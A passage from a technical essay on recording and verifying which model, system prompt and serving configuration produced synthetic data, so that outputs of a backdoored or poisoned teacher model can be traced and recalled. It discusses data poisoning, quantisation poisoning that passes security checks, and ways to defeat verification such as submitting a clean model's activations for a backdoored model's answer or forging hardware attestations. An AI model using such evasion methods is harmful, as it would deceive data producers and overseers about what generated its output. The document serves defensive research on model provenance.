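A hash of the weights would not have changed when OpenAI edited the sycophantic GPT-4o's system prompt, or during Anthropic's sampling bugs. Even an exact hash can identify the wrong model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate for Claude Fable 5 on one benchmark, ProgramBench, so attaching the hash of Fable's weights to those results would have identified a model that produced none of the answers.

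A teacher's identifier therefore has to describe a response, which depends on more than the checkpoint. In July 2026, 商傳媒 reported on a proposal that every response carry a signed statement with the model's identifier, a hash of its weights, their precision and a hash of the system prompt. Those four items are a good core, but they leave out several parts of the system that could give a teacher a trait or a fault.

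Adapters, steering vectors and the tokenizer also need hashes. The tokenizer's hash should ideally cover the chat template too, a small program that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into one text for the model. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction without changing the weights or the visible system prompt.

The serving build is a version label for the routing, safety and sampling software. An assigned label is good enough here, as long as the provider never reuses it. A hash of all the software would be hard for an outsider to interpret, because the software runs on many machines and changes often.

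The record also needs the name of the model that answered. If a fallback model finished an interrupted answer, the record needs two entries, one for each model, showing which part of the text it wrote. Start and end times in UTC and the provider's request ID let someone match the record to anything the provider publishes or looks up later.

The following record is for an invented request to Claude Fable 5 in September 2026. A classifier flagged the question, which was about software exploits, and Opus 4.8 answered instead. The hashes and labels are also invented, and the hashes are shortened.

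| Field | Value | Needed for | Can an API customer store it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested name and service | claude-fable-5, Claude API | Recall and reproduction | Yes |
| Model that answered | claude-opus-4-8, whole answer | Recall and reproduction | Yes |
| Root of its weights | 5b0e…c41a | Recall and reproduction | No |
| Adapters and steering vectors | None | Recall and reproduction | No |
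| Tokenizer and chat template | e27d…08b6 | Recall and reproduction | No |
| Provider's system prompt and configuration | 91f3…7d20 | Recall and reproduction | No |
| Serving build | build-4471 | Recall, if the software had a serious fault, and reproduction | No |
| Start and end time | 2026-09-14, 09:41:07 to 09:41:32 UTC | Recall | Yes |
| Request ID | req-83c1 | Recall, with the provider's help | Yes |
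| Hash of the unedited answer | c6a9…12ef | Recall, to match the record to its row | Yes |
| Producer's own prompt and settings | 3d58…f904, at most 4,000 tokens | Reproduction | Yes |
| Chip type and batch size | Trainium, 48 requests | Reproduction | No |

The producer can fill in half of these fields alone. Only the provider can supply the others, and it could do so without revealing the model. Nobody can reconstruct billions of weights from their root hash. The full list of tensors would show the model's architecture, so a provider might publish only the root hash. A system prompt is easier to guess than weights, because an outsider can hash likely prompts and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long secret number to the prompt before hashing it, as long as it uses the same number until the prompt changes.

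A single hash of the whole configuration is useful for detecting that something changed, but bad for a recall, because a new batch size would change the hash just as a new checkpoint would. OpenAI's system_fingerprint has this problem. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to the dated snapshot "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" for two months in 2026 and received 163 different fingerprints. The most common one came with only 8.4% of the responses. If that snapshot turned out to have a backdoor, a search by fingerprint for the data it generated would need all 163 values, and possibly others that the researchers never saw.

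Separate fields can take up little space because most of them stay the same for thousands of requests. A producer can store each complete configuration once and put its 32-byte hash on every row, which adds 32 megabytes for a million rows. The times, request IDs and answer hashes differ for every row and take additional space. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing a product's components, can store these fields, although Sharif notes that neither verifies them cryptographically.

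### Five identifiers, five changes

The table compares five identifiers a producer might store with each row of synthetic data. "Yes" means the identifier alone would still be enough to find the right rows after the change in that column.

| Identifier | Re-pointing | Changed system prompt | Quantisation | Fallback | Later rename |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias from the request | No | No | No | No | No |
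| Dated name from the request | Only if the provider never redirects the name | No | No | No | Only with a list of old and new names |
| system_fingerprint | Partly | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Root of the weights that answered | Yes | No | Yes, but without the link to the source | Yes | Yes |
| Full record | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the link | Yes | Yes |

The dated name is more reliable if the producer copies it from the API response, because the name returned there usually reveals redirects and fallbacks. It still doesn't show whether the system prompt changed or whether a host served rounded weights under the original name.

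The fingerprint's one clear strength is that it can match rows across model names. In Ristea and Mavroudis's data, the alias "gpt-4o" returned 137 different fingerprints, and 121 of them also appeared under "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Someone with the fingerprints could have recognised rows from the same servers under either name. Such matches help even when no model has been renamed, because one model often has several names at once.

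An honest provider could get most of the benefit of the root hash from a build number it never reused, because a recall only requires the label on the data to match the label in the warning. But the hash is also the same at every company that serves those weights, and anyone can check it if the provider releases them.

### The notice has to use the same identifier

In a recall, a reader has to match the records attached to the data against the provider's notice of what was compromised, which is possible only through a field that both contain. If every row has a perfect root but the notice lists only "the version of X on our API from May 2 to May 9", the root is useless unless somebody publishes which root was in service that week. If instead the notice contains only a root and the rows contain only a name, every row under that name is suspect.

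Ordinary software avoids this because vulnerability advisories and company inventories use the same labels. When a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j was disclosed in 2021, its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE-2021-44228) listed the affected version numbers, and companies could look for those numbers in their inventories. Under Ecma International's standard, purls are meant for both bills of materials and vulnerability advisories, so the same string can appear in both.

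Notices about hosted models have been much vaguer. OpenAI gave no exact version for either the sycophantic GPT-4o or the withdrawn o4-mini snapshot. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a more serious case from late December 2025, when reports appeared that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Authorities in Europe and the United States took action, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. Even if Grok's users had stored a hash with every output, they would have had no published hash to compare it with.

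Better records will therefore help little if notices stay the same. In November 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, released one framework for signing models and another for responding to AI incidents (OASIS, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). Signing and incident response need a common identifier. Maruseac hopes that signed records will eventually feed into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps how software components depend on one another. A user could then mark a dataset as bad, and GUAC would list the models trained on it. For a compromised teacher, the search would have to go from teacher to dataset to student, and it would stop at the first step where the identifiers didn't match.

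A useful notice would give the root, every name and alias that pointed to it, and any affected system prompts or serving builds. It would also state when the version started and stopped serving requests in each service and region. Those times matter most for current data from closed models, because very few rows have a hash of the teacher's weights, but many producers have stored request times or could still start recording them.

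More precise times let a producer discard far fewer sound rows. In the invented recall of "chat-latest", a safety margin of one day at each end meant discarding up to 22,000 sound rows. The producer was generating about 7.6 rows a minute, so if the notice gave both times to the minute, and OpenAI had switched all its servers at once, only about 15 rows would be uncertain. If the rollout took six hours, about 2,700 rows would be uncertain at that end, so a notice should include the rollout's duration.

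An outsider who finds a backdoor in an open-weight model can also publish a warning with the model's root hash the same day, and it will cover every exact copy, whatever its name or host. If the fault is in a closed model, they can report only a name, a time and perhaps a request ID. The provider then has to look up which weights were behind that name at the time, so it needs to log every change and keep the log for as long as people use the data.

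It could also publish the log. Each line would list a time, a service, a model name and the root that the name pointed to from that time on. A producer who had stored only the model name and request time could look up the root years later, provided no fallback model had answered. The 2026 log for "chat-latest" would have had six lines by the end of November.

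## How could a data producer verify the identity of a model it cannot inspect?

A provider could put any root it liked in such a log, and customers of a closed model don't have the weights to check it against. A digital signature takes almost no computing, but it shows only what the provider claimed. A mathematical proof that particular weights produced an answer currently takes about 70 times as much computing as generating the answer.

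### Commitments and signed receipts

A commitment is a published value that ties a provider to particular weights without revealing them. A root hash nearly does this already, but anyone can use it to test a guess. If a company sells a public model under its own brand, a competitor can hash the public weights and recognise them. As with a system prompt, the provider can prevent this by adding a secret random number $s$, known as a salt, before hashing the root $R$:

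$$C = H(s, R)$$

The provider publishes $C$ when it deploys the version. If the version later turns out to be compromised, the provider reveals $s$ and $R$, and anyone can check that they hash to $C$. The provider can't name a different model instead, because it would have to find a second pair with the same hash.

With salting, two hosts that serve the same public weights would publish different commitments, so a search for one host's commitment would miss the other's data. A host of open-weight models should therefore publish the unsalted root.

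A signed receipt connects the commitment to one answer:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k\big(C,\ H(n, x),\ H(y),\ t\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $t$ the time and $k$ the provider's private key. The producer chooses $n$, a random number that stops a middleman from reusing an old receipt. Anyone with the provider's public key can check the signature, and changing one character of the answer makes the check fail.

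*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a way to add such signatures to existing APIs. A customer can require a signature, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. AEX hashes the whole response, including the model name, so the signature would also cover $C$ if a provider put it in another field.

When an answer arrives in pieces, AEX numbers and hashes each piece, then adds it to a running hash:

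$$\text{chain}_i = H(\text{chain}_{i-1},\ H_i)$$

Dropping or reordering a piece changes every later value. If Fable 5 began an answer and Opus finished it, a producer who saved only the first message could not reproduce the signed value, so they would know that something was missing.

Receipts would work well against dishonest resellers. If DeepSeek signed its answers, a reseller who sent V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash could not produce a receipt from DeepSeek for V4 Pro. Guan cites an audit of 17 unofficial API services that researchers used in 187 papers. In that audit, 45.83% of the tested endpoints failed a model identity check.

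Signed receipts work less well against a dishonest provider, which could sign the commitment for one model while running another. Guan states that AEX does not prove which weights ran, that no hidden prompt exists, or that the signer is honest. Even so, a false receipt is lasting evidence of a lie, unlike a vague model name. And in many of the known cases, nobody suspects the provider of lying. Honest receipts would have shown at once whether "chatgpt-4o-latest" served the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025 and, if so, the minute it stopped.

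### A log that customers can compare

A provider could still tell two customers different things. Suppose it points "model-x" to a new version on October 7. If it shows Alice a log whose fifth line gives the commitment $C_5$ and shows Bob a log whose fifth line gives $C_5'$, neither customer sees anything wrong.

The provider can make this kind of lie detectable by building a Merkle tree from the log's lines and signing the tree's root together with the number of lines. Alice and Bob then hold signatures over the same line count, five, but different roots. An honest log of five lines has only one root, so both signatures prove the deception to anyone who sees them together.

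Somebody has to compare the roots, however. Independent organisations can do this by countersigning the roots they see, and a customer's software can reject any root without a countersignature. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs, called Certificate Transparency, to expose fraudulent website certificates.

The tree also makes it hard to alter earlier log entries. If the provider signed five lines in October and eight in December, it can use a few hashes to show that the first five are unchanged, which it couldn't do if it had deleted one of them. The provider could also hash each hour's receipts into one value and add that to the log, so that nobody could create a receipt months later and backdate it.

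An honest provider may serve two versions at once, for instance during a gradual rollout. The log then needs an entry for each version, listing the regions and hours in which customers might have received it. But if everyone sees the same false entry, comparing logs won't reveal that it is false.

### Running the model again

Someone who has the weights can check a receipt by running the model on the same prompt, but rounding can make the answers differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model that always chose the most likely token gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

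*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal activations instead of its words. As the model generates text, the provider's software records the 128 largest values in the final hidden layer and their positions. It uses the largest values because rounding errors barely change them. The software encodes this record as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full activations. The checker then runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

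Checking a text is much faster than generating it, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC while training a reasoning model on answers generated by other people's untrusted computers. The check ran up to 100 times faster than the generation. The computers' owners earned a reward for valid batches and a penalty for invalid ones, and since they didn't know which batches would be checked, they had an incentive to be honest on all of them. The developers were in almost the same position as a data producer, except that they had the teacher's weights.

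Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models failed to detect small deviations such as quantisation. They also point out that activations show only that the right model *could* have processed the text. An attacker could have a backdoored model write an answer, run the clean model over it, and submit the clean model's activations. *INTELLECT-2* checked the sampling separately, but TOPLOC alone could miss a compromised teacher.

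Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. Many servers pick tokens by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. The random seed determines the noise, so a checker with the same seed can recompute it. For token $i$, with score $\ell_i$, noise $g_i$ and temperature $T$, the total is

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

and the penalty for the provider's token $t^*$ is

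$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_{t^*}$$

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model gives "cat" a score of 5.0 and "dog" 4.8. The seed adds 0.3 to "cat" and 0.9 to "dog", so the totals are 5.3 and 5.7. A provider that returns "dog" gets a penalty of zero, and one that returns "cat" gets 0.4. Rounding alone should change the choice only when the totals are almost equal. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest.

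The checker averages the penalties over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. Rounding a model to four bits was almost perfectly detectable within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999). Detecting a smaller change, such as storing the server's intermediate results at eight-bit precision, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Many dataset rows are shorter than that, so the method can check for subtle changes in a group of rows but not in each row separately.

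Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the provider, but the provider has to let customers set the seed and tell them how it samples. There is no sampling noise at temperature zero, so customers of open-weight hosts can use the method today. A dishonest host could then serve the right model only at temperature zero. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect four-bit rounding, but it has the same gap as TOPLOC.

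All three methods require the reference weights, which most producers using a closed model don't have. An outside auditor could hold the weights for them. The auditor would first hash the weights to check that they match the public commitment, then rerun some of the producers' prompts. This would require producers to trust the auditor's result and the provider to trust the auditor with the weights.

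It is also uncertain how well these methods would separate two neighbouring snapshots. The DiFR experiments covered rounding, wrong seeds, wrong temperatures and sampling bugs. A new snapshot after months of training probably differs more from the original than a four-bit copy does, but a model with a small adapter that adds only a backdoor could differ much less.

### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which software they are running. The software runs in a protected area with encrypted memory that even the server's owner cannot access. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs a report containing the hash with a key built in by the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against the software the provider published. The program can also include its own public key in the report,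 so the customer can check that the answers come from that program.

The weights are usually too large to hash every time the program starts. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in protected hardware, solves this with a technique that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software. Its Modelwrap system hashes the weights in small blocks, combines the hashes in a tree, and commits to the root hash. The operating system checks each block as it reads it from the disk. If a block doesn't match, the read fails and the model can't load.

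With this method, the producer needs neither the weights nor an auditor. Benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 chip have mostly found that the protected mode slows language models by less than 10%. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the method is available now to anyone who has to show an auditor that a model ran in a controlled environment.

The producer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program inside the protected area. Somebody has to read that program's code, because if it can load an adapter over the network or pass a request to another server, a valid attestation is weak evidence of which model generated the answer.

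Physical access is a bigger problem. noze notes that the H100's guarantee does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, and in 2025 researchers with access to a server's hardware showed that they could extract keys and forge attestations. A provider usually owns its servers or rents them from a close partner. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless host, a reseller or a remote intruder, but less well against a determined provider.

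### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The provider proves that it knows weights that match the commitment $C$ and produce this answer from this prompt, without revealing anything else about the weights.

An old trick for matrices shows why checking a computation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose somebody claims that $AB = D$ for three matrices with $n$ rows and columns. Multiplying $A$ by $B$ in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ steps. A checker can instead pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

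$$A(Br) = Dr$$

which takes only about $n^2$ steps. If $D$ is wrong, a random $r$ will almost certainly expose it. Proofs for language models apply related ideas to every layer. The checker doesn't have the weights, so the provider also has to prove that each value it reports agrees with the commitment.

The difficulty has been the amount of computation the provider must do. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights of Llama-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens would take 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. That estimate is probably too high, because a provider has to commit to the weights only once and can run a finished answer through the model in a single pass.

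In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, called the overhead prohibitive and proposed lighter proofs.

By the end of the year, full proofs had become much faster. In August, the Attestable project reported proving 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, although noze found nothing public that would let an outsider repeat the benchmark. On November 2, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, whose code is public. It proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each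 token. At that speed, a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the other resource requirements. The provider spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, which is enough for about 16 million requests. The customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once and 18.78 megabytes for each proof. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. On average, FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as simply running the model, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

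FlashProve is still a prototype. Claude helped build it, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the three agree. The software that generates the proofs is not formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't let a false proof pass a sound checker, but it could leak information about the weights.

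### Checking a sample

A data producer doesn't need a proof for every row. Suppose the provider signs a receipt for each of a million rows, and only afterwards does the producer choose $m$ rows at random and demand proofs for them. If a fraction $f$ of the receipts is false, the chance of missing all the false ones is

$$(1-f)^m$$

With 300 proofs, the producer has a 95% chance of catching a provider that lied about 1% of the rows. At FlashProve's average overhead, this adds about 2% to the computing needed for the dataset. The check works because the provider signs for every row before it learns which ones it has to prove. Refusing to prove a row would itself be suspicious.

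Sampling is much less likely to detect a small, targeted substitution. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models, regardless of model or dataset size. If another model had secretly written 250 of the million rows, 300 proofs would have a 7% chance of finding any of them. To reach 95%, the producer would need about 12,000 proofs, which would increase computation by about 86%.

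The table compares the cost of the methods for a million rows of 1,024 tokens each, with every row covered.

| Method | Extra computing for the provider | Data for the producer to store | Who can check it | What the producer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts and a public log | Almost none | Less than 1 GB | Anyone | The provider's word |
| TOPLOC | Very little | About 8 GB | Someone with the weights | That the model which processed the text also wrote it |
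| Token-DiFR | None | A seed for each row | Someone with the weights and the sampling code | The person checking |
| Hardware attestation | Usually less than 10% | Less than 1 GB | Anyone | The chip maker, the serving software and the building's security |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the original | About 19 TB | Anyone | The software that checks the proofs |

### The call for attestable model identity

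A proposal called "attestable model identity" would attach a signed statement to every response. 商傳媒 took the proposal from an article in the technology publication MarkTechPost. Its supporters want hardware to generate the signature so that the statement could serve as evidence in court.

Part of their argument concerns consumer protection. American law usually treats access to a model as a service, so warranty rules written for goods are hard to apply, and much depends on the contract. The Federal Trade Commission's rules on deception might apply if a company hides a substitution in its documentation and sets the defaults against the customer's interest. A signed receipt would help a data producer who had been served the wrong teacher model in such a dispute.

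The article's argument about evidence is less convincing. It cites Rule 901(b)(9) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence and India's 2023 evidence law, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam (section 63), to argue that a lawyer who can't say which model, version and precision produced a text has a gap in the chain of evidence. But the US rule also calls for evidence that the system produces an accurate result, which a hash of the weights can't provide.

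Sharif also cites silent substitution by API providers when arguing for signed lineage. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that participants paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, and judged it feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could use such proof to confirm that the model in service is the one that outside evaluators tested. Developers could use it to catch an insider who had tampered with a deployed model.

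### Cost, fixes and secrecy

Cost is a good reason not to prove every answer with FlashProve, but it doesn't explain the lack of signed receipts, which need only a few hashes and a 64-byte signature. Hardware attestation is harder to judge because it has little effect on speed, but a company like Anthropic, which runs Claude on three kinds of chip, would have to build and maintain it for each one.

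Providers also need to fix problems quickly. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night, and customers would not have wanted it to wait for an auditor. With a log, the provider can record a change as it happens and explain it later. With attestation, each new build of the serving software has a new hash, which the provider can sign and publish automatically. Outside review of the code takes longer, so for a while customers would have to accept a build that nobody independent had read. FlashProve's 39-minute commitment is needed only when the weights change, and the provider can complete it before launch.

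Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, but neither a salted commitment nor a zero-knowledge proof reveals the weights. Hardware can also protect them on a customer's premises. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a format in which a provider states which serving software may access its confidential weights, and a single changed measurement can lead to a refusal. The format is at an early stage, and Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the format's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

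A log would reveal how often a provider changes its models and whether two product names share the same weights. A proof usually requires a public description of the computation, which would reveal the model's architecture. All of this would be useful to competitors. A provider could delay publishing some of it, for example by logging a salted commitment now and revealing later what it stands for. Producers could still sort their rows by version in the meantime.

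A delay would not help a provider that wants to hide the change. Anthropic's first plan for Claude Fable 5 depended on customers not knowing when a hidden safeguard had weakened an answer. They could have found out from an accurate receipt with a field for adapters and steering vectors. In this case, no cryptographic method can satisfy both the provider's wish for secrecy and the producer's need to know what generated the data.

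### Verified and still compromised

A receipt, attestation or proof, like a signature on model files, is still valid if the weights contained a backdoor when the provider hashed them. The quantisation poisoning that Sharif cites succeeded 88.7% of the time, and the models passed all the standard security checks, so a provider could commit to such a model without knowing it was poisoned.

A proof also has to cover the provider's system prompt, for example through a second commitment, because a system prompt alone can give a teacher model a trait.
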